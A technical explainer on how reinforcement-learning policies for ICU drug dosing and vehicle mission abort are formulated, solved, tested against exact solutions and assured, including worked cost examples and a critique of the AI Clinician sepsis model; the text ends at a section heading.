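# Deep reinforcement learning for drug dosing and mission abort: how learned policies are tested and assured

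## Learned policies for dosing and abort, and what must be shown about them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. Researchers have proposed learned policies for choosing drug doses in hospital and for deciding when a vehicle or machine should abort its mission and head for safety. A hospital or operator considering such a policy has to do most of the work of evaluating it before using it on a patient or an aircraft.

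Drug dosing and mission abort use the same mathematics and occasionally concern the same subject. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) cites one model in which the mission is a course of chemotherapy and an infection may force doctors to stop it.

### Two decisions in one form

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to describe such a problem. It consists of the states the patient or vehicle can be in, the available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

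Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, used hospital records to turn insulin dosing in intensive care into a reinforcement learning problem. Each time the blood glucose of a patient on an insulin infusion is measured, the choice is to leave the rate alone, change it by some amount or stop the infusion. The state is what the record holds about the patient at that moment, drawn from 140 possible features such as laboratory results and other drugs. The reward depends on the next glucose reading. Calculated from their formula, it is highest, at 0.51, for a reading near 112 mg/dL, and falls to about −0.29 for 300 mg/dL and about −0.31 for 40 mg/dL. A clinician might well object to scores that close, since a reading of 40 is an emergency and a reading of 300 usually is not, but training optimises the reward exactly as people wrote it.

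*Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) models the abort decision for a system that is healthy, defective or failed, such as a drone on an inspection flight. At each sensor signal, the policy either continues the mission or aborts it. An abort starts the return, which lasts for the rescue time, and the drone can still fail before it gets home. The model uses costs instead of rewards. If the drone aborts and returns safely, the cost is C_m, for the failed mission. If it fails at any point, including during the return, the cost is C_m + C_s, for the mission and the vehicle. A finished mission with a safe return costs nothing. Minimising expected cost is equivalent to maximising expected reward when reward is defined as negative cost.

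In both dosing and abort, nobody can see the whole state. A failed drone is obvious, but a defective one flies much like a healthy one, and the operator has only imperfect signals of a defect. The standard remedy is to track a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the signals so far. Suppose that 2% of drones have a defect at this point in the flight, and that the sensor raises an alarm on 80% of defective drones and 10% of healthy ones. After one alarm, the probability of a defect is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, by Bayes' rule. A second alarm raises it to 57%, if no new defects arise in between.

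In a worked example, C_m is 1 and C_s is 10. A defective drone has a 30% chance of loss if it finishes the job and flies home, and 8% if it turns back at once. For a healthy drone, the chances are 1% and 0.5%. When the estimated probability of a defect is 14%, the expected cost is about 0.6 for finishing and 1.2 for aborting, so the drone should carry on. At 57%, the expected costs are about 1.9 and 1.5, so it should turn back. Continuing is a little better than these figures suggest, because a drone that continues can still abort at the next signal.

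Nobody can list the hidden states of a critically ill patient so neatly. Frost and Harris recommend using a recurrent neural network (a network that reads a sequence step by step) to compress the history of observations and doses into a summary. This summary replaces the belief, though it is not a set of probabilities.

### Value, the Q-function and deep RL

The value function, V(s), is the expected total reward from following a policy from state s onward. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. One version of the insulin problem uses a γ of 0.999 per minute, so a reward an hour away keeps 94% of its weight and a reward a day away keeps 24%.

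The Q-function of the best possible policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The value of an action is, on average, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state, and V(s) is that highest Q.

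In an invented insulin example, a patient's glucose is high. The reward is 1 if the next reading is in range, 0 if it is still high and −5 if it is low. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the current value estimates for those three states are 6, 4 and 1. Keeping the insulin rate unchanged brings glucose into range 30% of the time and leaves it high 70% of the time, so Q is 0.3 + 0.9 × 4.6, or 4.44. Raising the rate brings glucose into range 70% of the time, leaves it high 20% of the time and makes it low 10% of the time, so Q is 0.2 + 0.9 × 5.1, or 4.79, and the policy recommends raising it. If the chance of a low reading were 15% and the chance of an in-range reading 65%, Q for raising the rate would be about 4.27 and the recommendation would reverse. An error of five percentage points is easy to make when estimating the probability of an uncommon harm.

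The calculation assumed known probabilities, but RL can work without them. Q-learning, a common method, starts with arbitrary estimates. After each observed step, it moves the estimate for the action taken a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The temporal difference is the gap between the estimate and this target, and learning stops as the gap shrinks to zero.

When there are few states, a table can hold all the Q-values. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, describes such a table for the anaesthetic propofol, with a reward that rises as a brain-activity index of the depth of anaesthesia nears its target. Although the only choice is whether to dose every five seconds, two minutes of treatment allow more than 16 million dosing sequences. A table cannot hold the Q-values for every state of a patient with 140 features, or of a vehicle whose health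 varies continuously. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns Q-values, or an action directly. *A dynamic multi-task selective execution policy* (2025) uses deep RL for this reason, in a numerical example of a drone with several reconnaissance tasks.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a policy is spread through the weights of a network, any particular decision is hard to understand or justify.

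### Learning from records and learning in a simulator

All of these methods need experience to learn from, and dosing and abort usually get it from different places.

Learned policies for intensive care dosing are trained on existing records. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline RL as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that medical work tends to use this approach for safety and ethical reasons. The policy that produced the records, usually the clinicians' own practice, is called the behaviour policy.

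The maximum in the Bellman equation can make a network overvalue unusual doses. The records hold few examples of these doses, so the network's Q-values for them are close to guesswork, and some are too high. The maximum selects the doses with inflated values, and each round of learning passes those values back to earlier states. *ALPACA* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for Alzheimer's treatment, calls this extrapolation error the primary failure mode of offline RL. Some algorithms reduce the statistical error by lowering the estimates for rarely seen actions, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that this cannot repair a causal effect the data never identified. Clinicians treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture, and a larger network does not recover the missing reasons.

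Abort research mostly uses a simulator, a program that supplies the next state and the reward for any action. A policy can lose thousands of virtual drones in training without the loss of a real one. Imrie and colleagues describe training in simulation as typical for physical systems, because training needs enormous numbers of observations. They say the simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the conditions of use, and its inputs to the policy have to resemble those of the deployed system. Any shortfall adds to the simulation gap, the difference between a policy's results in the simulator and in the real system.

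The division is not strict. The propofol policy that Ribba describes learned from simulated patients. Because the study was theoretical, the simulator could be the true model of the drug's effect, which nobody has for a real patient in surgery.

### What the two uses share, and where they part

A wrong dose cannot be undone, and neither can the loss of an aircraft. According to Zhao, the evidence a policy needs depends on whether its mistakes can be reversed. An app that sends low-risk messages can learn cautiously on live users, while a policy that controls a drug or device may need evidence beforehand and close oversight. Policies in both fields therefore cannot learn by experimenting freely, as RL ordinarily does.

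The worst outcomes are also rare, so even a long trial may contain none of them. Sun and colleagues cite about 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for emergency medical helicopters in the United States, roughly a third of them fatal. At that rate, a test programme would average one accident every 22,000 hours or so. They put electrical failure of the heart-lung machine used in cardiac surgery at about 1 in 1,000 cases.

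Outcomes also arrive late. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses 17 clinical features as the state, steroid doses in steps of 50 mg as the actions, and a basic reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death. The algorithm has to estimate each dose's contribution from that single number. The study also tests a version with small rewards at each step for improving organ function and falling glucose, capped so that they cannot override survival. Aborts provide even less information, since a drone that turns back leaves no evidence of whether it would have made it.

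Dosing and abort policies differ in the evidence available for testing them. *Insulin4RL* alone contains 376,310 decision points from 12,209 patients, all reflecting choices by real clinicians. Real aborts are few, and research on them consists mostly of models. Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed 59 articles published up to February 2023 and found no evidence that anyone had used the resulting policies in practice. The applications were illustrative, and drones were the most common. Someone assessing a dosing policy therefore has plenty of outcomes but cannot be sure why each patient received a particular dose. An abort model specifies all the causes, but whether it resembles any actual vehicle remains an open question.

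### The claims an assessor must establish

Five claims must hold before anyone should rely on a learned policy. They largely overlap with Zhao's "evidence ladder" for healthcare, which runs from formulating the problem to monitoring after deployment.

1. The problem is posed correctly. The states, actions, timing and reward match the real decision. A recorded "action" may be an order that nobody carried out, and a policy can exploit a gap in the reward while remaining mathematically optimal. In an abort model, the doubtful items are more likely to be the rescue time, the sensor's error rates and the ratio of C_s to C_m.
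2. The value estimate is sound. For dosing this means off-policy evaluation, an estimate of how the new policy would do from data that a different one produced. It depends on the records containing enough patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would give, and millions of records can hold almost nothing on a rare action in a rare state. For abort the estimate is as good as the simulator.
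3. People can inspect the behaviour. Policy extraction, which fits a small readable rule to the network, is one route. The rule has to match the network closely, because an explanation can sound plausible and still misdescribe what drives the decisions.
4. Something bounds the harmful actions. A good average can conceal a rare disaster, and in the insulin arithmetic a 10% chance of low glucose did not stop the higher dose from winning. Zhao argues that absolute clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, since optimisation can trade them away against gains elsewhere. They need a limit outside the reward.
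5. Benefit appears in real use. Clinicians accept, alter, delay or ignore advice, so patients receive the joint product of the policy and the staff, which no calculation on old records has tested. Practice and patient populations also change after launch.

A failure early in the list can make later work worthless. A precise value estimate is useless if the reward is wrong, and a policy can stay within every limit and still do no good.

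### The assurance case

Engineers collect claims like these in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), centres on claims and the argument and evidence that support them. An earlier text in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, requires a top-level claim, an argument that works down through subordinate claims, and, at the bottom, evidence and explicit assumptions. Medicine and aviation both use assurance cases, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* covers both fields alongside rail, nuclear power and defence.

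For the insulin policy, the top claim might be that its advice causes dangerously low glucose no more often than current practice does, in adult patients on an insulin infusion in one named unit where a nurse is free to override it. The claim is limited to these conditions because a policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping. The five claims support this top claim, each with its own evidence. The assumptions would include that the records contain everything that influenced the nurses' choice of infusion rate. Many clinicians would dispute this assumption, which is a good reason to write it down.

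*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for such arguments about machine learning components, and Imrie and colleagues adapt the method to RL. Their version has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data, training, verification and deployment. The requirements are numerical. In their running example, a delivery vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. The requirements mostly concern whole sequences of behaviour, because one action by a learned policy is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until the policy is finished. If the policy fails a requirement, the work returns to an earlier stage.

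Regulators demand more before giving approval. The ISO/IEC text sets requirements for the structure of a case but not for the quality of its contents, so a case can conform fully and still rest on poor evidence.

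## Formulating the abort decision and knowing the right answer in simple cases

A mission-abort policy determines what to do when completing a mission conflicts with getting the vehicle back. Aborts need not involve danger. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a late train that turns round before its terminus, cutting the current journey short so that the next one can leave on time. Many of the published abort problems are small enough to solve exactly or nearly exactly, so an assessor can compare a learned policy with a known solution.

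### What an abort model has to specify

Rodrigues and colleagues classify abort models by the mission, the return, the system and the way the system deteriorates. Of the 59 articles they reviewed, 54 model one system with one target, and five model several systems sharing several targets. A separate group of articles allows another attempt after an abort.

Returning to safety after an abort can be trivial. Sun and colleagues mention paper mills, where operators can halt a machine almost at once. A drone, however, has to fly home, and the return flight may be faster or slower, or more or less dangerous, than the flight out.

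Deterioration comes from shocks, wear or both. In a direct-shock model, the system fails after a set number of shocks. In an indirect-shock model, each shock raises the failure rate. In a multi-state model, the system goes from good to defective to failed, and in a continuous-wear model, damage builds up to a critical level.

The oldest model in the review, from 1974, concerns the computers on a crewed flight. The crew aborts once the number of failed computers passes a threshold, however much of the flight is left, a drawback the model's developers pointed out. Research on the subject began to grow rapidly only in 2018. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018) set out to calculate the probability of mission success when aborts are possible, which traditional reliability models could not do. Another 2018 rule in the review is to abort if a given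 number of shocks arrives before a critical time.

A small example shows why the time matters. A vehicle has three identical units, one running and two in reserve. Shocks arrive at random, on average once every 50 minutes. Each shock destroys the running unit, so the third destroys the vehicle. The return takes 10 minutes. As in the earlier drone example, the penalty is 1 for a failed mission and a further 10 for a lost vehicle.

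Suppose one shock has already struck and 40 minutes remain. The chance of two more shocks before the mission ends is 19%, so finishing has an expected cost of 11 × 0.191, or 2.10. The chance of two more during the return is under 2%, so aborting has an expected cost of about 1.18, and the vehicle should turn back. With 20 minutes remaining, the expected cost of finishing falls to 0.68, and the vehicle should go on. If the operator ignores the chance to abort later, the better choice switches from aborting to finishing at about 28 minutes remaining after one shock and about 15 minutes remaining after two.

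### Two ways to state the goal

Most modellers either maximise the probability of mission success while keeping the probability of survival above a set minimum, or assign a cost to each kind of failure and minimise the expected cost. Every article in the review uses one or both of these objectives.

Success also needs a careful definition. Rodrigues and colleagues treat completing the mission and surviving the return as separate events, so a drone can succeed and then crash on the way home. Sun and colleagues set their costs so that such a flight counts as a failed mission. That definition suits a drone that carries its photographs home better than one that transmits them as it flies.

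### A worked example

This example keeps the costs of 1 and 10. A defective vehicle fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per minute, so it survives t minutes with probability e^(−0.01t). A healthy vehicle never fails. Let p be the belief that the vehicle is defective, R the number of minutes until it is safely home if it finishes the mission, and w the rescue time. For now, the only choices are to finish or to abort immediately.

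Expected cost of finishing = 11 × p × (1 − e^(−0.01R))

Expected cost of aborting = 1 + 10 × p × (1 − e^(−0.01w))

With 40 minutes left and a 10-minute rescue, the expected loss is 3.63p for finishing and 1 + 0.95p for aborting, where p is the believed probability of a defect. The two are equal when p is about 0.37, so the vehicle should abort if p is higher. With 15 minutes left, the expected loss for finishing is 1.53p. Even if a defect is certain, the loss is 1.53 for finishing and 1.95 for aborting, so the vehicle should never abort.

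For a known defect, p is 1 and the comparison simplifies. Aborting is cheaper when 11e^(−0.01R) is less than 10e^(−0.01w), and taking logarithms gives

R − w > ln(1 + 1/10) / 0.01 ≈ 9.5 minutes.

When a vehicle is known to be defective, aborting is worthwhile only if it cuts the time exposed to failure by more than 9.5 minutes. With a 10-minute rescue, more than 19.5 minutes of the mission must remain. In general, the required reduction is ln(1 + C_m/C_s)/λ, where C_m and C_s are the mission and vehicle costs and λ is the failure rate of a defective vehicle.

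The belief above which the vehicle should abort changes quickly with the time left:

| Minutes left if it finishes | 10-minute rescue | 20-minute rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | never abort | never abort |
| 20 | 0.96 | never abort |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The thresholds are only as accurate as the failure rate used to compute them. If a defective vehicle actually fails at 0.02 per minute, the threshold for 40 minutes left and a 10-minute rescue drops from 0.37 to 0.24.

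A survival floor can lead to a different decision from the cost calculation, even with the same numbers. Suppose the operator requires a 95% chance of survival from this point on, with 40 minutes left in the mission and a 10-minute rescue. Finishing meets the floor only if the estimated probability of a defect is at most 0.15. At 0.30, the floor therefore requires an abort, whereas continuing has the lower expected cost. The cost calculation would give the same 0.15 threshold if the operator valued a lost vehicle at about 27 failed missions instead of 10, so a floor implies a price for the aircraft even if the operator set it to avoid choosing one.

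Above a belief of about 0.53, even an immediate abort gives less than a 95% chance of survival, so the operator needs another rule. This problem arises because the example applies the survival floor in mid-flight. Rodrigues and colleagues state the floor for the mission as a whole, so it can hold on average while some flights have a much higher risk.

### What waiting is worth

These thresholds leave out the option to abort later, which can matter a lot. Suppose one more sensor reading will arrive in five minutes, and the sensor again raises an alarm on 80% of defective vehicles and 10% of healthy ones. There are 40 minutes left, the rescue takes 10 minutes, and the belief in a defect is 0.40.

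Aborting now costs 1.38 and finishing regardless costs 1.45. Waiting for the reading and aborting only if there is an alarm costs 1.12, including the risk of losing the vehicle during the five-minute wait. Having this one reading available raises the belief above which an immediate abort is the best choice from 0.37 to about 0.57.

For a longer sequence of readings, we repeat the same comparison at every step, working backwards from the end of the mission. This is the Bellman equation applied to beliefs, and the resulting model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

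### The hidden-state solution

Sun and colleagues solve a problem of this kind for their system of healthy, defective and failed states. They assume that the rescue time never decreases as the mission goes on and that starting the return does not change how the system deteriorates. Both assumptions can fail. They point out that a drone visiting three sites may be closer to home at the third than at the second, and a damaged aircraft may well fly more gently once the pilot decides to turn back.

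They also usually assume that a defective system has a higher failure rate than a healthy one, and that the rate does not fall as the defect ages. Under these conditions, after a certain time aborting is never worthwhile, whatever the sensors show, because so little of the mission is left. On some missions aborting is never worthwhile at any time, because completing them matters so much compared with losing the system. The worked example has both features. Its cut-off comes when finishing would take only 9.5 minutes longer than the rescue.

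#### Does a certain defect ever mean carrying on?

In the worked example, the rule is to abort if the belief in a defect is above a single threshold. Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that, even in the simplest Markov version, aborting before the cut-off time is optimal only when the belief lies in an interval whose upper end is below one. The optimal policy would then continue the mission when a defect is certain, even though it would abort when a defect is only probable.

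The formal result, their Corollary 2, is more limited. It divides the mission into three stages:

- Early on, abort if the belief exceeds a threshold, with no upper limit.
- In a middle stage, abort if the belief lies between a lower and an upper limit. This interval may be empty.
- After the cut-off time, never abort.

They attribute the upper limit to the time a rescue takes. A system close to failure will probably fail on the way home, so aborting does little to save it and it might as well continue the mission.

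With constant failure rates, however, the middle stage never occurs. For a system in a known state, aborting is better than finishing exactly when the chance of surviving the extra minutes, given that the system would survive the rescue, is below C_s/(C_m + C_s), which is 10/11 in the example. At every later minute, a system that is healthy now has a failure rate no higher than one that is already defective, so it is at least as likely to survive the extra minutes. If aborting is not worthwhile for a system known to be defective, it is therefore not worthwhile for a healthy system or for one whose state is uncertain. The option to abort later only strengthens the case for continuing. The simple example and Corollary 2 therefore give the same kind of rule, a threshold with no upper limit until the cut-off.

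Even when a vehicle is almost certain to be lost, aborting can be better than continuing, because the mission is almost certain to fail too. If a damaged vehicle fails at a rate of 0.5 per minute, with 40 minutes of the mission left and a 10-minute rescue, aborting has a slightly lower cost (10.93) than finishing (11.00).

The same reasoning holds if the failure rate rises as a defect gets older, but not if the rate falls. Suppose a new defect causes failures at 0.1 per minute for ten minutes and is harmless after that. With a 10-minute rescue, the vehicle goes through the whole dangerous period whether it aborts or finishes the mission. Aborting then costs 7.32 and finishing costs 6.95, so a vehicle known to have just developed the defect should carry on. Sun and colleagues have a separate result for failure rates that can fall, which still allows an upper limit but no longer guarantees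 the cut-off time.

### The cost of a wrong Markov assumption

A three-state Markov model assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how long a defect has lasted. A vehicle that has flown with a defect for an hour is as likely to fail in the next minute as one whose defect has just appeared. Sun and colleagues drop this assumption by dividing the healthy and defective states into many short stages, so that the current stage indicates roughly how long the vehicle has been in that state. They prove that the resulting decisions approach the optimal ones as the approximation gets finer.

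Their test case is a simulated fixed-wing drone inspecting power lines 8 km from its base. The outbound flight and inspection take 160 minutes, a sensor gives a signal every minute, and a rescue takes at most 25 minutes. The signal is red in 90% of readings from a defective drone, but also in 26% of readings from a healthy one. They set both the mission cost and the loss cost at 2,000, so losing the drone is far less serious, relative to the mission, than in the worked example.

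These costs make aborts rare late in the flight. A defect takes about 96 minutes on average to cause a failure. By the formula above, an abort in the Markov version is worthwhile only if it saves at least ln(2) × 96 minutes, or about 67 minutes. After about minute 93 it saves less than that, so turning back is not justified even when a defect is certain.

Sun and colleagues tried two patterns for the time from defect to failure. One has a single peak, and the other mixes fast defects, which take 32 minutes on average, with slow ones, which take about 160. Both have the same overall mean, so a Markov model matched to the mean is the same for both. They also tested two other rules, one that counts alarms and one that uses predicted remaining life, each tuned to minimise cost. Each figure comes from 10,000 simulated missions.

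| Policy | Cost, single peak | Cost, fast and slow defects | Drones lost per 100 missions, fast and slow | Missions completed per 100, fast and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm count | 1,063 | 1,293 | 26.8 | 62.1 |
| Predicted remaining life | 1,090 | 1,249 | 29.4 | 67.0 |
| Three-state Markov | 1,063 | 1,295 | 27.2 | 62.4 |
| Many-stage model | 1,013 | 1,116 | 24.6 | 68.8 |

The Markov assumption raises the cost by 4.9% with the single peak and by 16.0% with the mixture. Sun and colleagues put the penalty near 20% in their introduction, slightly more than the main results support. When they varied the mission cost and sensor quality in the mixture case, the increases for the simpler policies were mostly between 5% and 18%.

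Most of the extra cost comes from missions that the Markov policy fails to complete. It safely aborts about 10 missions in 100, compared with 7 for the many-stage model, and still loses more drones, probably because it cannot tell the two kinds of defect apart. A defect that has lasted an hour without a failure has a 96% chance of being the slow kind, so a policy that ignores elapsed time will turn back some drones that could have finished.

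These percentages do not carry over to a real fleet, where a drone that crashed on a quarter of its missions would soon be withdrawn. Sun and colleagues deliberately made defects and failures common because otherwise most simulated missions would have had no failure, making the policies hard to compare.

### Why researchers bring in deep RL

Even with a single drone, the standard algorithm took about 63 hours to find a policy. Sun and colleagues cut that to under six hours by using what they had proved about the shape of the solution. They judged that a system with three hidden working stages was probably about the largest they could solve to high accuracy by dividing the beliefs into a grid. The finished policy runs in real time because the slow computation happens before the flight.

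The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If each drone can be in one of three states, ten drones have 59,049 joint states and 20 have about 3.5 billion. If the drones are identical and fail independently, the model only needs to track how many are in each state, which reduces the ten-drone case to 66 states. These counts are not enough when the drones differ, occupy different positions or affect one another's chances of failure.

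A system with many components does not necessarily need a neural network to decide when to abort. *New optimal mission abort policies for coherent systems using signature* (Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein, 2025) derives abort rules for multi-component systems from the system's signature, the probabilities that the system fails at the first, second or each later component failure. For example, a system that needs two of its three identical parts always fails at the second part failure, so counting failures is enough. *Minimizing expected losses in multi-component missions with task reduction and abort options* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) lets components take on less work as well as abort, and calculates the policy with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two component* (2026) covers two components that cannot undergo rescue at the same time. Because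 one may have to wait for the other, the best abort policy for each depends on both.

Deep RL becomes attractive when health varies continuously and the policy must choose among many actions. *A dynamic multi-task selective execution policy considering stochastic dependence* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) models a drone with several reconnaissance tasks on one flight. The state consists of the drone's health, its location and which tasks it has completed. At each decision, the policy picks the next task or aborts. Wear and shocks depend on each other in the model, as they would if a jolt did more damage to a worn drone than to a new one.

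Liu and colleagues also use action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If the drone has completed the second task, the mask excludes that task however highly the network scores it, so the network doesn't have to learn this obvious rule through penalties. The mask doesn't stop the drone from choosing an unfinished task that is too dangerous unless the designer masks that too.

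Jun Yang's later paper, *Dynamic Mission Execution and Abort for Unmanned Swarms in Adversarial Environments* (2026), applies multi-agent deep RL to groups of vehicles facing an opponent. In multi-agent learning, several decision-makers learn together, so each one's best action can change as the others' policies change. Assessing a swarm policy means examining the group's behaviour as well as each drone's, because one drone's abort can leave the others with more work and more exposure.

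*A heuristic solution approach for dynamic mission abort problem* (Yeşiltepe, 2024) uses an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The system's wear increases by random amounts and never reverses, and action masking enforces limits on repairs. Yeşiltepe divides the wear into discrete levels and compares the learned policy with classical dynamic programming, the backward calculation described above. This is a stronger check than a comparison with another heuristic, because dynamic programming gives the optimal policy for a discrete model that is small enough to solve. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024) also applies deep RL, to simulated air-taxi emergencies.

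### Known answers as test cases

An assessor can test a deep RL method by training it on a small problem with an exact solution and comparing the learned policy with the exact one. The test should use the same kind of network, reward and training procedure as the real problem. If the method cannot find the right rule for one drone with one kind of defect, there is no reason to trust it with twenty drones.

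The worked example gives several such tests. In each, the rescue takes 10 minutes, a defective vehicle fails at a rate of 0.01 per minute, and a healthy vehicle does not fail.

| Test | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| Defect certain, 15 minutes left | Continue |
| Defect certain, 25 minutes left | Abort |
| 40 minutes left, no more sensor readings | Abort above a belief of 0.37 |
| 40 minutes left, one more reading in five minutes | Abort now above a belief of 0.57 |
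| 40 minutes left, mission cost raised from 1 to 3.5 | Continue at every belief |

The two rows with different thresholds are especially useful together because they can show whether a policy has learned when to wait. A policy that aborts at 0.40 in both has not learned the value of waiting, while one that does not abort at 0.50 in either may be waiting for information that will never come.

Counting wrong decisions is a poor way to score these tests because some errors add much more to the expected cost than others. With no further readings and a belief of 0.40, finishing instead of aborting adds 0.07. At a belief of 0.90, the same mistake adds 1.41, twenty times as much. A policy can agree with the optimal rule in 99% of states and still make its few errors where they add the most cost. The assessor should therefore report the added cost as well as how often the policy agrees with the optimal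 rule.

For a small model, the assessor can calculate that added cost exactly. For a larger one, the assessor has to estimate it by simulation, which may take more runs than expected. In Sun and colleagues' mixture case, the average cost over 10,000 missions has a standard error of about 17, or 1.5% of the cost. Detecting a 1% difference between two policies with reasonable confidence would take about 190,000 independent missions per policy. Testing both policies on the same sequence of random failures and signals usually reduces the number of missions needed.

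Some problems are too large to solve but still have provable features that an assessor can check. If failure rates do not fall with age, the policy should never abort after the cut-off time. With constant rates in the three-state model, stronger evidence of a defect should never change the decision from abort to continue. Sun and colleagues prove that their algorithm preserves the rule that a less healthy system has an expected cost at least as high as a healthier one. They note that approximations such as neural networks generally do not guarantee this, so the assessor has to test a learned policy for it.

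Other exact models extend these checks to more cases. *Adaptive Mission Abort Planning Integrating Bayesian Parameter Learning* covers a system whose rate of damage is at first unknown but becomes clearer during the mission. It shows that an optimal abort threshold exists and moves in a consistent direction. *Mission based system emergency risk management* uses a railway signalling case study and identifies conditions in which a system should abort in every state or should not start the mission at all. Training a policy only on missions already under way may leave out the choice not to start. *An optimal joint maintenance and mission abort policy*, by Zhao, Wei and colleagues, covers missions that can be completed over several attempts, with maintenance to raise the chance of success. Aborting one of these attempts gives up less than aborting a single-attempt mission, and a learned policy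 should take that into account.

An assessor can check a swarm policy in a similar way by simplifying the swarm until the right answer is known. With one drone left, the policy should match the single-drone solution. With several drones that share no tasks and fail independently, each should behave as if it were alone. If the policy passes, the assessor can restore the shared tasks and linked failures one at a time and see where its behaviour changes. These tests can catch a reward with the wrong sign, a rescue time in the wrong units or a network that does not respond to elapsed time before such faults become hard to find, but they cannot reveal an error that appears only when all the shared tasks and linked failures are present. Extracting a small decision tree from the network can make the thresholds easier to read.

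The assessor also has to be sure that the expected answer is right. An assessor who treated the interval in Sun and colleagues' introduction as a general rule would expect a three-state Markov policy to continue the mission when a defect is certain, and would fail a policy that correctly aborted. The opposite mistake is possible for a defect whose danger passes with time. Before using any published rule as a test, the assessor should check that its assumptions about failure rates and rescue time hold in the simulator used to train the policy.

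## Turning patient records into a dosing problem

An abort model starts with its states, probabilities and costs already defined, but an intensive care record defines none of these. It holds timestamped blood pressures, laboratory results, pump rates and notes that staff entered while looking after a patient. Before learning can begin, someone has to choose which patients to include, how long a time step lasts, what the state contains, which doses count as the same action, what earns a reward and when an episode ends. Some of these choices change most of the doses that the finished policy recommends, even though they can look like routine data cleaning.

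### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known example, the AI Clinician, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors still dispute the right balance between fluid and vasopressors, as Habli, Lawton and Porter explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020).

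| Choice | AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Cohort | 17,083 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays in Boston |
| Time step | 4 hours |
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables |
| Action | One of 25 combinations: five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor |
| Reward | +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not |

The cohort size comes from *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which used the system in a later experiment with doctors. The developers assigned each four-hour block of a patient's data to a state and counted how often patients moved from each state to every other after each action. They then solved the resulting MDP. The AI Clinician uses a table instead of a neural network because it has only 750 states.

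The table of transition probabilities has 750 × 750 × 25 entries, about 14 million, which is a lot to estimate from 17,083 patients. Patients in a similar cohort had about 13 time steps each. At that rate, the records would hold about 220,000 decisions, an average of 12 for each combination of state and action, with far fewer for the combinations that doctors avoid. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark built from the same database, deals with this by allowing an action in a state only if doctors took it there a minimum number of times, and by removing states in which no action qualifies.

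According to the code page for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician*, the team built 500 versions of the model, picked the policy that scored best on a separate set of Boston patients, and tested it on a second American database. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that the system's decision was as good as or better than the doctors' 98% of the time, in an analysis covering 96,000 patients. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended. But no patient in the study received a dose because the system recommended it. "Better" here means a higher estimated value, and mortality may have been lowest where the doses agreed because those patients were easier to treat.

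Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the original paper's figures showed a policy of giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Septic patients are unlikely to do better untreated, so either the model or the scoring had to be at fault.

Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method without the original code, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one example, a patient's mean blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch, while the rebuilt policy recommended neither treatment. This example doesn't show what the original policy would have done, because it involves only one patient and a reconstruction. The no-drug result is harder to dismiss because it came from the developers'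 own figures.

### Choosing patients and ending episodes

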